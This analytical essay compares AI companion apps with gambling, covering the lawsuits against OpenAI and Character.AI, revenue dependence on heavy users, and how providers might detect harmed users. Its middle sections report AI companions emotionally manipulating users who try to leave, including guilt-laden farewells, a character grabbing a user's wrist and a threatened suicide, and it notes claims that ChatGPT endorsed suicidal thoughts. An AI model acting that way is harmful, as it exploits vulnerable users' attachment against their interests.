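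OpenAI faces a larger group of cases. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, sued in 2025. They claim defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death, and also rely on the state's unfair competition law, according to MLex's *OpenAI*. Claimants in other cases say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or endorsed suicidal thoughts. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of these cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). One judge can now manage their preparation for trial, but each claimant still has to prove what happened to them.

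In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation that represents families, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Besides negligence and product liability, the suits accuse OpenAI of invading privacy and deliberately encouraging suicide, according to *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026). Deliberate encouragement is much harder to prove than negligence because it depends on what the company intended.

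### When the defendant runs out of money

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming high costs, possible liabilities from litigation, and dealings with regulators. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites a declaration by the company's chief executive that computing alone cost $10 million a month in 2025, while monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. The company would have lost money even without lawsuits, so its collapse is poor evidence that liability forces companies with dangerous products out of business.

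Character.AI's bankruptcy does show a weakness in relying on compensation, because a bankrupt company may be unable to pay victims in full. For example, if ordinary creditors are owed $50 million and only $10 million is left for them, a family with a valid $5 million claim receives $1 million. Bankruptcy also generally pauses private lawsuits against the company. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI said it wanted to sell its assets free of existing claims, which would generally protect a buyer from paying for earlier harm.

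The app itself is likely to survive. On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the bidding for the app and its AI models, with an offer of more than $32 million in cash and other benefits. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and other assets. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that the court hearing on both sales is set for 7 and 8 December, and that the new owner will not receive under-18s' accounts and data.

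Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia have intervened in the bankruptcy to ask the court to exclude sensitive data, and models trained on it, from the sale. Jones points out that deleting a child's conversations does not remove what a model learned from them. The FTC has made companies destroy algorithms built with improperly obtained data. In a case like this one, such an order could deprive a company of something valuable even when it has little cash left to pay damages.

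### The social media verdicts

Lawsuits over addictive social media have gone further than those over gambling or chatbots. Section 230, a federal law, broadly protects online services from liability for what their users post, so the claimants argued that the companies' own design features, such as endless feeds and notifications, had harmed them.

In October 2023 a California judge dismissed the product liability claims but allowed a negligence claim to continue, as she recalled in the *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024). A federal court in the same state treated some features as products, so whether such features legally count as products remains unsettled in California too. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that the California judge sent three cases to bellwether trials, which test how juries respond to claims that many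 other people have made.

In March 2026 the first of these juries found Meta and YouTube negligent. It awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The same month, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating state consumer law. That case was mainly about misleading the public and failing to protect children from exploitation, so the California verdict is the better guide for companion apps.

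The verdict shows that a jury can hold a company responsible for features that encourage compulsive use, but other juries don't have to agree, and higher courts can overturn it. The sum was also tiny for companies of this size, although thousands of similar claims could add up to a significant amount.

### Whether AI claims are stronger than gambling claims

Chatbot providers cannot easily use the argument about regulation that defeated Macek. No agency licenses them under detailed rules, so a judge could not infer from such rules that lawmakers had deliberately left out a duty of care. Cote also thought that the New York gamblers were trying to get round the legislature's decision to legalise online betting, but lawmakers had made no equivalent decision to permit companion apps. The argument may become easier to use as states pass chatbot laws, because providers could then say that lawmakers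 had already chosen their obligations. Legislators can prevent this by stating that a new law does not replace negligence claims.

Claims against chatbot providers have another advantage, mainly over claims against social media companies, because providers control their chatbots. Meta can argue that other users' posts caused the harm, whereas a chatbot's replies come from a model that the provider trained or chose. But gambling operators also design their own apps, and DraftKings still won. Courts that refuse to treat information as a product could also side with chatbot providers. Leeson cited a Pennsylvania ruling that a book's contents are not a product, and a chatbot's replies may resemble a book more than a betting app does.

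The age of many claimants makes a bigger difference. Judges often tell gamblers that they are adults who chose a legal activity and knew they might lose. That argument is much less persuasive when the user was 14 and thought of a chatbot as a partner. But some of the cases involve adults. Zane Shamblin, whose family is suing OpenAI over his suicide, was 23, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

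The kind of harm also matters. The New York gamblers lost because their injuries were mental and financial, an objection that doesn't apply to a death. An adult who sues over sleep and friends lost to a companion app might still fail for the same reason. The current lawsuits therefore give little indication of whether courts would compensate emotional dependence itself.

### Proving that the chatbot caused the harm

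Causation is the hardest part of most of these claims. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened anyway. A teenager may use a chatbot heavily because he is already depressed, just as a VIP scheme may attract people who already have gambling problems. OpenAI has argued in the Raine case that Adam had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

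Research on groups of users can help, but it may not settle an individual case. Suppose 30 in every 1,000 heavy users develop severe depression in a year, compared with 20 in every 1,000 otherwise similar people who do not use the app. If the app explains the difference, it caused 10 of the 30 cases. The chance that it harmed any one of those 30 users is therefore one in three, and civil courts generally require more than one in two. On these figures alone, a typical claimant would lose, even though the app harmed a third of the 30. Claimants relying on such figures could typically win only if the app more than doubled the risk.

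Evidence about the individual can change those odds, and chatbot users often have more of it than gamblers do. A betting record shows when someone lost money but seldom why they placed the next bet. A chat log may show that a user hesitated, that the chatbot encouraged him, and what he did next. California's courts commonly ask whether a company's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, so it need not have been the only cause.

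A provider could still use the reasoning in *Calvert* to argue that a user would have become just as attached to a rival app. That argument is fairly convincing for general loneliness or overuse, since many apps offer affection at any hour. It is much less convincing when one chatbot encouraged a particular act, because a rival might have refused. Courts are therefore better suited to cases with a dangerous conversation on record than to cases where dependence develops over months and a lawyer cannot point to any single message.

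## Does companion-app revenue depend on harmed users?

How hard a company fights a new rule depends partly on how much of its income comes from the people the rule would protect. If companion apps earn little from the users they harm, the companies that run them can afford to help those users, and the comparison with gambling is weaker.

The answer depends on how many customers suffer harm and how much more each of them spends than other customers. If h is the proportion who suffer harm, and each spends k times as much as another customer, their share of revenue is hk ÷ (hk + 1 − h). For example, if 2% of customers suffer harm and each spends ten times as much as another customer, they supply 17% of revenue. Researchers have estimated both numbers for gambling, though their estimates are not very consistent. For companion apps, how a provider charges gives some idea of how large k could become.

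### How much gambling revenue comes from the heaviest customers

The best British figures come from company records that David Forrest and Ian McHale obtained for *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*. The records cover a year of transactions, up to June 2019, from 139,152 accounts at seven large online operators. Forrest and McHale ranked customers by total stakes. Ranking them by losses would have given odd results, because about a tenth of customers finished the year ahead and other customers' losses paid for their winnings. For example, if one customer loses £100, three lose £10 each and a fifth wins £50, the operator keeps £80, and the biggest loser's £100 is 125% of that.

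| Customers, ranked by amount staked | Minimum staked in the year | Share of all stakes | Share of operators' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | £70,176 | 57.7% | 37.4% |
| Top 5% | £12,420 | 82.4% | 66.9% |
| Top 20% | £1,389 | 96.2% | 89.2% |

The bottom half of customers together supplied 0.5%. The paper's averages imply that a customer in the top 1% lost roughly £10,000 in the year, more than a third of the median household's disposable income, while one in the bottom half lost less than £3.

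Ordinary businesses also depend on their biggest spenders. Forrest and McHale cite a study of 339 American companies in which the top fifth of customers supplied an average of 67% of sales. Online gambling's 89% is higher, but neither figure shows whether the customers could afford what they spent.

### What share comes from problem gamblers

Gambling companies' records do not include customers' scores on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, so researchers usually have to ask people about both their gambling and their spending. *Is the economic model of gambling dependent on problem gambling?* (Wardle, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2022) uses a survey of British adults who bet on sport at least once a month before the pandemic. Of the 2,980 who gambled between August and October 2020, 14.1% scored 3 or more on the index, and they accounted for 43.5% of the money spent. On average, they spent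 nearly five times as much as the other gamblers. They accounted for over 80% of spending at online casinos and a much smaller share of spending on lotteries.

Wardle and colleagues list other estimates, ranging from 15% of revenue in the United States to 65% in Puerto Rico, with Canada at 32% to 35% and Australia at 40%. They also cite a British estimate by Landman Economics that problem gamblers supplied 20% of online gambling profits and people at moderate risk another 17%.

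Definitions explain some of the variation. Landman's figure nearly doubles, from 20% to 37%, if it includes people at moderate risk, who score 3 to 7. The 43.5% in the survey of sports bettors also includes them.

Researchers also measure spending differently. Most people in that survey probably reported what they spent without subtracting their winnings. In the company records, the top 1% of customers placed 58% of stakes but supplied only 37% of revenue, because they lost less of each pound they staked. If problem gamblers, like other heavy players, lose less of each pound, a survey of gross spending will overstate their share of the operator's revenue.

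Gamblers also misremember how much they won or lost. Forrest and McHale cite a study in which 514 customers of an Australian betting site reported their results for the previous 30 days, and only 4.1% came within 10% of the true figure. Heavy gamblers typically underestimate their losses, according to *Concentration of gambling spending by product type*, and surveys probably reach too few of them, so surveys could also understate their share. But online panels whose members answer surveys for small rewards may contain too many problem gamblers.

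A few extreme answers can also change the result. Earlier British research capped reported spending on most activities at £501 a month, while Wardle and colleagues kept people who reported spending £100,000 or more on a single activity in three months. Leaving those people out reduced the share of spending that came from gamblers with higher scores.

Operators may have better information. The Gambling Commission has asked them to estimate how much of their revenue comes from people with gambling problems, but the answers are commercially confidential.

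### Why heavy spending is not the same as harm

Bank records don't rely on gamblers' memories, and they cover every operator a person pays electronically. Kasra Ghaharian and colleagues used them in a *Public Health* article to study more than 243,000 British gamblers. According to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, where Ghaharian works, nearly a quarter of these gamblers had a net loss of more than £150 over 30 days, which would now trigger Britain's financial vulnerability check, and this group accounted for about 92% of all spending.

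That 92% comes from everyone over the threshold, not only from harmed customers. Spears (2026) reports in *A quarter would trigger the UK’s gambling financial risk check, study finds* that about half of these people were "diversified spenders", whose gambling seemed proportionate to their income and who also spent money on things like travel and eating out. The rest showed more signs of financial risk. Spears does not report how much of the 92% came from each group, which one would need to know to estimate how far revenue depends on harm.

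Bank records also have gaps. In *Across the Bettor-Verse* (Ghaharian, Peterson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study that Ghaharian also led, the median of 650,502 gamblers lost £95 in a year. *Scaling Up the Evidence* (Murphy and Muggleton, 2025), a commentary on that study, points out that the data exclude cash, which people with gambling disorder may use to hide their betting. The sample also included only people who had applied for a credit rating.

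A Finnish study cited in *Gambling consumption and harm*, a review of the research, measured the overlap between heavy spending and problem gambling. Out of every 1,000 gamblers, 28 had a gambling problem, and the 42 heaviest spenders supplied half of the money. About 12 people were in both groups, so most of the heaviest spenders were not problem gamblers, and most of the problem gamblers were not among the heaviest spenders. The 28 problem gamblers supplied 18.8% of the money, about eight times as much per person as other gamblers.

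Differences in income help explain this. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Patterns of Play* (2021), which used HSBC bank data, identified a group of customers who deposited large amounts but appeared able to afford them. An American researcher quoted by Clark thinks most gambling problems probably occur among people on lower incomes who bet smaller sums. An operator could protect many of those customers without giving up much revenue.

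Problem gamblers supply a disproportionately large share of gambling revenue. Most national estimates put that share at roughly a fifth to two fifths, and it is probably higher for online casinos. This gives operators a strong reason to ignore warning signs, although many could survive without the money.

### Who pays for companion apps

To answer the same question for companion apps, researchers would need to know how much each user spends and which users are harmed. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) mentions a married man who spent $10,000 on purchases for a virtual girlfriend, but one case does not show how many users spend that much or how much of any provider's revenue they supply.

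Even good revenue figures could be misleading, because people can use many of these apps without paying. Character.AI's chief executive said in the company's bankruptcy case that monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, puts Character.AI's active users at 28 million. The two figures may not cover the same period, but together they suggest monthly revenue of at most about 19 cents per active user.

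If all of that money had come from $10 monthly subscriptions, fewer than 2% of users would have paid it. Revenue would have been more concentrated than in online gambling, even though nobody paid more than $10 a month. A better comparison would include only paying users and test whether some spend far more than others, and whether the heaviest spenders are the ones who suffer.

### How pricing changes the incentive

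Heavy use by a flat-fee subscriber costs the provider money, but emotional dependence can still be profitable if it stops people from cancelling.

Suppose a subscription costs £10 a month and each message costs the provider half a penny. A casual user who sends 300 messages a month and cancels after four months brings in £34 after computing costs. A dependent user who sends 1,500 messages a month brings in only £2.50 a month, but stays for two years and so brings in £60 in total. If each message cost a penny, the provider would make £28 from the casual user and lose £120 on the dependent one. Computing therefore has to be expensive for a flat fee to deter providers from encouraging heavy use.

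The most profitable subscriber pays every month and never opens the app. Subscriptions therefore give providers a reason to make cancelling difficult, even if they have no interest in prolonging conversations. Rauh and colleagues found that four of the five companion apps they examined lacked clear information about how to unsubscribe.

In-app purchases let one user spend far more than a flat fee would allow. In the five apps, users could spend virtual currency on things such as items for their character and extra or better AI-generated content. They often have some currency left over, which gives them a reason to return. If someone has 30 coins and the cheapest item costs 50, they have to earn or buy more, or waste the 30 they have.

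Companion apps can also use the relationship to sell. Replika showed the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens, and the companion expressed pleasure when the user bought something for it. A lonely user may find it harder to refuse a purchase that seems to make a companion happy.

Advertising revenue increases with use, but one person can see only so many adverts in a day. If adverts appear at a constant rate, someone who uses an app for five hours a day brings in 30 times as much as someone who uses it for ten minutes. In the British gambling records, the average customer in the top 1% was worth more than 3,000 times as much as the average customer in the bottom half.

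Adverts might earn more if the companion itself delivered them. Figueroa wants to prohibit undisclosed promotions in these conversations, because users reasonably believe they are confiding in a companion, not dealing with a salesperson. He acknowledges that the financial harm from any one advert may look trivial, but he is more concerned about the effect across millions of conversations.

### How companions discourage people from leaving

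Rauh's team also looked at whether the products themselves put pressure on users. They counted 276 dark patterns across the five apps, which they define as interface designs that manipulate information or choices to benefit the designer at the user's expense, whether or not anyone intended this. Of these, 87 involved unclear, missing, delayed or misleading information, and another 100 involved the way the app presented choices. More than half of those 100 made one option more prominent than another, for example by placing a large "subscribe" button near a small "X".

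The remaining 89 did not fit the existing categories, and the researchers disagreed about 12% of them. They were unsure, for instance, whether some adverts and rewards for inviting friends were manipulative or ordinary marketing. The total is an unreliable way to compare apps, since researchers will find more to count in an app with more screens. Still, the examples show that providers pushed users hard to pay, often by hiding the price of a feature until someone tried to use it.

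Farewell messages provide more direct evidence about dependence. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave. Some messages appealed to guilt, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" In another, the character grabbed the user's wrist to stop them from leaving. These tactics led to a statistically significant increase in engagement among people from the general population. De Freitas's review does not give the size of the increase, so it can't show how much extra use or revenue the tactics produce.

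De Freitas explains the effect with two human motives. Attachment makes people seek comfort from someone they rely on, and caregiving makes them want to comfort someone who seems distressed. A user who leaves a pleading companion gives up a source of comfort and may also feel they are abandoning someone in need. De Freitas predicts that pleading messages will have a stronger effect on users who are already attached. If he is right, experiments on the general population underestimate the effect on the people most at risk.

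For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had had romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, and 13 also shared extracts from their chats. When one student said he was tired of studying, his companion replied that he might stop talking to it once his life improved. A woman who was about to delete her app said the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything". Another participant's companion threatened suicide when she tried to end the relationship, which frightened her even though she knew it was not a real person.

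These accounts are disturbing, but they are weak evidence about business models. The suicide threat came from a character that a user had based on someone in a book who had a mental illness, so the chatbot may have been playing that role. The tired student was talking to ChatGPT, and five other participants also had relationships with general-purpose chatbots. Clinging behaviour can therefore appear without a companion app's pricing to encourage it, perhaps because a chatbot told to act as a romantic partner imitates needy lovers in fiction.

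Chen and Hiniker describe the systems as "designed to hold onto users tightly", but interviews with users cannot show what the developers intended. They recruited some participants by contacting people who had posted publicly about their experiences, so the study also cannot show how common this behaviour is. Six of the 16 participants had ended their relationships.

### The case against the comparison

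Many people get something they value from a companion app. De Freitas also led experiments in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard. Over a week of daily use, participants felt better after each conversation, but the improvement did not build up from day to day.

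Results from longer studies are mixed. In a six-week study of students, those assigned a companion designed to support wellbeing did better than those without one. In another study, texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did, although the people in the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. De Freitas also cites a four-week trial and a year-long study that raised concerns about companions replacing human contact. Neither had a comparison group that did not use AI, so it is unclear whether people would have been better off without it.

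Frequent use is poor evidence that an app harms someone. Short-lived relief gives people a reason to come back every day, which benefits the provider. But people also phone a friend every evening because it cheers them up, and few would call that exploitation.

A more basic difference from gambling is that a companion app's provider does not automatically gain anything when a user loses sleep or drifts away from friends. When a gambler loses the rent, that money is the operator's income. Under a flat subscription, a long night of conversation also costs the user nothing extra.

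Providers can also decide not to pursue unhealthy use, and OpenAI's policies on emotional reliance are a step toward that. A provider's promise to do this is more credible when its pricing means it would lose little revenue by keeping the promise.

### Which business models resemble gambling most

The formula at the start shows how much the charging method could matter. The table assumes that 2% of users suffer harm. The amounts of revenue from those users are illustrative because the design studies did not measure spending.

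| How the provider charges | Revenue from a harmed user, compared with another user | Share of revenue from harmed users |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | The same | 2% |
| Advertising | 10 times as much | 17% |
| In-app purchases without a spending limit | 100 times as much | 67% |

Unlimited in-app purchases come closest to gambling, especially when users pay for random rewards, as they may in Linky's card game. Without a spending limit, a few users can supply most of the revenue, including money they cannot afford to lose. The provider may even have an advantage over a casino, because users can become attached to the character that benefits from their purchases.

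Advertising is less like gambling, because it rewards long use but limits how much revenue one person can bring in. Flat subscriptions are least like gambling, because a dependent user who would otherwise have left brings in only one more subscription. Their main danger is that a provider will use guilt or a confusing cancellation process to keep people paying.

Many apps belong in more than one row of the table. All five that Rauh and colleagues examined sold both subscriptions and virtual currency, so a company could truthfully call its product a subscription service while earning most of its money from a few heavy buyers of currency. We would then need to know how much those buyers spend and how many of them are harmed to tell whether the company's revenue depends on harmed users.

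## Can companies tell which users are being harmed?

A company has to identify harmed users before it can protect them. Gambling operators have detailed betting records, and researchers have tested how well algorithms can use these to identify problem gamblers. Researchers know much less about how to identify harmed chatbot users. Spending may reveal little, and a provider might have to analyse intimate conversations to learn more.

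### How an operator scores an account

The simplest method is to add up points for warning signs. *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) describes a score developed in meetings between five large operators and the Senet Group, an industry body. It covers nine behaviours, including failed deposits, late-night gambling and more frequent deposits, and gives each one 0 to 3 points. A total below 8 counts as no risk. The operator intervenes at 8, and the type of intervention changes at 10 and again at 15.

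A customer with 3 points for failed deposits, 3 for late-night gambling and 2 for more frequent deposits therefore just reaches the threshold. With one point fewer, he would be classified as no risk. When researchers applied the score to sports bettors at the bookmaker bwin, it would have triggered an intervention for less than 1% of them on an average day. That suggests the thresholds are high, although a score for one day will identify fewer people than a questionnaire about the past year.

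Machine learning replaces the fixed points with patterns from past accounts. Developers give an algorithm the records of thousands of customers and an outcome for each, such as whether they had a gambling problem. The algorithm finds which combinations of behaviour went with that outcome and uses them to estimate the risk for other accounts. The company decides how high the risk must be before it flags someone.

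Auer and Griffiths compared the account records of problem gamblers and other players among 945 customers of a European online casino who had completed the Problem Gambling Severity Index on its website. Over the previous 30 days, the problem gamblers had deposited less in total than the others, partly because 46% of them had taken a break from gambling, compared with 12% of the rest. But they lost an average of €68 on each day they played, while the others came out slightly ahead. They also deposited more often within a session and were more likely to run their accounts down to almost nothing. A threshold based only on monthly deposits would have missed many of the problem gamblers.

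### What the algorithms learn to predict

An algorithm can only learn to identify harmed customers if its developers know which past customers were harmed. Questionnaires are the most direct way to find out, but the people who answer them may not be typical customers. In Auer and Griffiths's sample, 26% scored 8 or more, probably because customers had to look for the questionnaire in the site's responsible gambling section.

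Some researchers use self-exclusion instead, because operators already record it. *Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2022) covers 25,720 customers in six European countries, 1.61% of whom excluded themselves in January 2021. Customers were most likely to exclude themselves if they had previously changed their limits or excluded themselves, used several payment methods, deposited repeatedly within a session and played many types of game. Adding the amounts of money involved to this information improved the algorithm's predictions only in Sweden. This is useful because operators often do not know what a customer can afford.

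Self-exclusion is a poor measure of harm, though. Most people with gambling problems never exclude themselves, and some people who exclude themselves don't have a problem. Auer and Griffiths cite a study of customers who closed their accounts for six months, just over half of whom did so within a week of joining. An algorithm trained on self-exclusion will also be best at finding people who are close to asking for help, rather than the people who would never ask, whom the company most needs to find.

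*Duty of care, data science, and gambling harm*, by Marionneau, Ristolainen and Roukka, reviewed 31 academic studies and 11 systems built by gambling companies or their suppliers. Most of the academic algorithms identified harm that had already happened. The studies also tended to combine individual bets into totals for a month or longer, which makes an algorithm too slow to respond to a binge on the night it happens.

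### How accurate the algorithms are

Researchers usually report the area under the curve, or AUC. If you pick one problem gambler and one other customer at random, the AUC is the chance that the algorithm gives the problem gambler the higher score. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect algorithm gets 1. Auer and Griffiths's best algorithm reached 0.73. The best ones for predicting self-exclusion ranged from 0.67 in Spain to 0.79 in Austria, even though the researchers tested each on a country whose data had not been used to train it.

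These algorithms are clearly better than guessing, but the AUC does not show how many of the flagged customers are at risk. Marionneau and colleagues criticise researchers for relying on the AUC when problem gamblers are a small minority. Only three of the studies they reviewed used a measure that reflects the share of flags that are correct.

An invented example shows why that share matters. Suppose 1% of a company's 100,000 users are at risk. A test that catches 80% of them finds 800 and misses 200. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,000, that adds 4,950 people. Only about one in seven of the 5,750 flagged users is at risk, because users who are not at risk outnumber those who are by 99 to 1.

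The result depends heavily on how common harm is. At 8.5%, the rate of problem gambling that Regulus Partners cited for online casino players, the same test would find 6,800 people and wrongly flag 4,575, so about three in five flags would be right. However, a test this good would normally have an AUC of at least 0.87, so most of the published algorithms would probably do worse.

Gamblers seem willing to accept many false alarms. In *Online Gamblers’ Preferences for Performance and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Murch, French and Kairouz (2025) showed 107 Canadian online gamblers charts of 36 imaginary detection tools. The tools they considered ready for use caught an average of 74% of people with gambling problems and correctly cleared 69% of the rest. Most published algorithms fell short of this standard. But the charts did not show how rare problem gambling is. If 1% of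 users were at risk, a tool that just met the standard would flag almost a third of all users, and only about one flag in 42 would be right. The participants might have been less tolerant if they had known that.

An algorithm can also become less accurate after a company starts using it. Ajhari, Aji and colleagues (2026), in *Online Gambling Detection Systems*, warn that changes in betting behaviour make detection less reliable unless developers update the algorithm. For example, a British algorithm that used £20 slot spins as a warning sign would have lost that signal when the £5 cap began. An algorithm may also work better for some age groups than others, which Murch's participants considered unfair.

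Outsiders cannot check most of the systems that operators use. Marionneau and colleagues found that the companies published general descriptions or promotional material but few details of their methods. One supplier, Xuvi, let operators choose which behaviour to treat as problematic. The academic research is not fully independent either, since five of the 31 studies had direct industry funding and another 12 disclosed industry connections.

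### Which responses can tolerate mistakes

Even when only one flag in seven is right, an operator can reasonably send every flagged customer a summary of their losses or stop offering them bonuses, because these steps do very little harm to the 4,950 people flagged by mistake. Closing all 5,750 accounts or contacting customers' relatives would be much harder to justify.

Stronger responses need a second check. If employees reviewed each flagged account and judged 90% of them correctly, they would confirm 720 of the 800 people at risk and wrongly confirm 495 of the 4,950 others, so about three in five confirmed cases would be right. Reviewing all 5,750 accounts at 20 minutes each would take more than 1,900 hours, or about a year's work for one person. Employees would also need new information, such as from a phone conversation with the customer, because they will tend to repeat the algorithm's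 mistakes if they look only at the data it has already used.

An operator that contacted all 5,750 customers would meet the British minimum for contacting or restricting customers, even though six out of seven contacts would go to the wrong people. A regulator could learn more by asking a random sample of customers to complete the severity index and comparing their answers with the operator's flags.

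### What OpenAI and MIT found

In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of how ChatGPT affects people emotionally. One was a four-week trial in which 981 people used the chatbot every day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. In every group, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to report more loneliness and emotional dependence, and less contact with other people.

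However, the researchers did not randomly assign how long people used the chatbot. Lonely people may have chosen to talk for longer, so the trial does not show that heavy use made people lonelier. A provider could still use the correlation to decide whom to check on, even if heavy use does not cause loneliness. But persuading those people to use the chatbot less would help only if their use was contributing to their loneliness.

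In the other study, software searched more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional content, and the researchers surveyed over 4,000 users. A small group of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and very heavy users were more likely to report dependence. A provider trying to detect harm could therefore start with its small group of heavy users, but it would miss anyone who was harmed without using the chatbot unusually heavily.

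In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of active users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups may overlap. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people.

OpenAI cautioned that small changes in how it measures such rare conversations could greatly change the estimates. The rarity also makes it harder to identify individuals. If 0.15% of 100,000 users are at risk, the test in the earlier example would find 120 of those 150 users and wrongly flag about 4,990 others, so only about one flag in 43 would be correct. A provider might detect explicit statements about suicide much more accurately than emotional attachment, which is harder to define. Attachment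 is not always harmful, so even a correct flag for it would not prove that someone needs help.

### Signs of addiction in Reddit posts

Researchers outside the companies rarely have access to chat records, so some study what users write about themselves. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments about addictive chatbot use. Among the 197 that described symptoms, the most common symptom was that the chatbot dominated the person's thoughts or behaviour (55%). About a third described conflict with work, study or other parts of life, and 23% described failed attempts to cut down.

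The researchers distinguished three patterns. In 125 cases people became absorbed in fictional worlds, in 86 they became attached to a companion, and in 13 they could not stop asking questions. A provider that looked only for declarations of love would miss many of the people in this sample. Some symptoms are also harder to detect than others. A provider might be able to see that one user kept deleting their ChatGPT account and coming back, but not that someone thinks about a chatbot all day.

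Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did a much larger study, *Frictionless Love*. They used a language model to search 248,830 Reddit posts and found 8,207 exchanges between people and AI companions. The model then labelled these exchanges for six signs of addiction. In a check of 40 exchanges, these labels were 80% accurate compared with those of human annotators.

The labels cover some fairly ordinary behaviour. One person wrote that they had sent their AI companion a picture of a burrito and were now blushing and distracted at work. The researchers count this as two signs of addiction, but a message from a new boyfriend could have the same effect. They acknowledge that their labels are not clinical diagnoses.

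Neither study can show how common addiction is. Shen's team searched for posts about addiction, so its sample overrepresents them. Agarwal's team included only fairly popular posts from the Character.AI forum, and dramatic stories may attract more votes. People who use a companion without problems have less reason to write about it, while some of those with the worst problems may never post.

The posts also cannot show what caused the problems people describe. Agarwal and colleagues found signs of disruption to daily life in 25% of exchanges with companions acting as coaches, a higher share than with companions acting as friends. The coaching may have caused some of this, but people also look for a coach when their lives are already going badly. Such studies are most useful for suggesting which signs to test. To find out whether those signs identify harmed users, researchers would need to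 follow a representative group and compare their chat records with independent assessments of their health and daily lives.

### Why chatbots are harder to monitor

A gambling operator knows exactly how much each customer has lost with it, but a chatbot provider that charges a flat fee has no equivalent figure. The provider can measure how long people use its chatbot, but someone who chats from midnight until six might be a nurse on a night shift, a programmer or a person who cannot stop.

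A company may be able to tell from a user's conversations with an AI companion that he is being harmed. He might say that he has missed work again because he was up all night talking to it, which is more informative than any pattern of gambling deposits. But many people use chatbots to write fiction, and a character's suicide threat does not necessarily reflect the user's own intentions. To tell the difference, the company may have to analyse more of the conversation, so reducing mistakes can mean intruding further on privacy.

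Monitoring users for signs of harm is much more intrusive with AI companions than in gambling. People tell companions about their health, their relationships and their sexual fantasies, often because they expect no one to judge them. If they learn that the provider is looking for signs of dependence, they may stop mentioning the problems it is trying to detect. A stored label such as "emotionally dependent" could also leak, or pass to a new owner if the company is sold.

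OpenAI's researchers used software to analyse conversations without reading them, which protects privacy reasonably well when the aim is to count affected users. To help a particular person, though, the provider has to connect the result to an account. It could limit the intrusion by first looking for users who spend many hours on the product or repeatedly delete their accounts, then asking them a few questions before analysing anything they have written. This would protect privacy better but miss more people, because some would deny having a problem.

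### When the same score helps to sell

The information that helps a company protect someone can also help it sell to them. Marionneau and colleagues found that the algorithm in one commercial gambling system, Bet Buddy, was offered for protective measures, promotions and preventing customers from leaving. These aims can conflict. If the algorithm predicts that a customer is about to exclude herself from gambling, the company could respond by sending her a helpline number, or a £50 bonus to keep her playing.

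Hopfgartner and colleagues acknowledge that operators could misuse their findings to reinforce harmful gambling. They argue that responsible behaviour makes more commercial sense because it increases customer loyalty. This argument offers little reassurance, because former British VIPs described receiving incentives to return after they had stopped gambling.

Regulators could let companies use a harm score to reduce marketing to a customer but never to increase it. Britain already has part of such a rule. It bans marketing to customers who show strong signs of harm, and it plans to ban companies from using financial risk assessments commercially. Companies could also record who looks at the scores and keep sales staff from seeing them.

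Even so, a company could obey the rule and train a separate sales algorithm on the same deposits and late-night sessions, which might then target the same people without using the harm score. Inspectors should therefore compare the offers customers receive. If flagged customers get ten bonus offers a month and similar unflagged customers get four, the company has a problem to fix, whichever algorithm chose the recipients.

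Inspectors could make the same comparison for upgrade offers and win-back messages in companion apps. They would also need to examine how the provider trains its chatbot, because software that detects a user's affection for a companion could help the provider notice dependence, but the provider could also use it in training to reward the chatbot for making people more attached.
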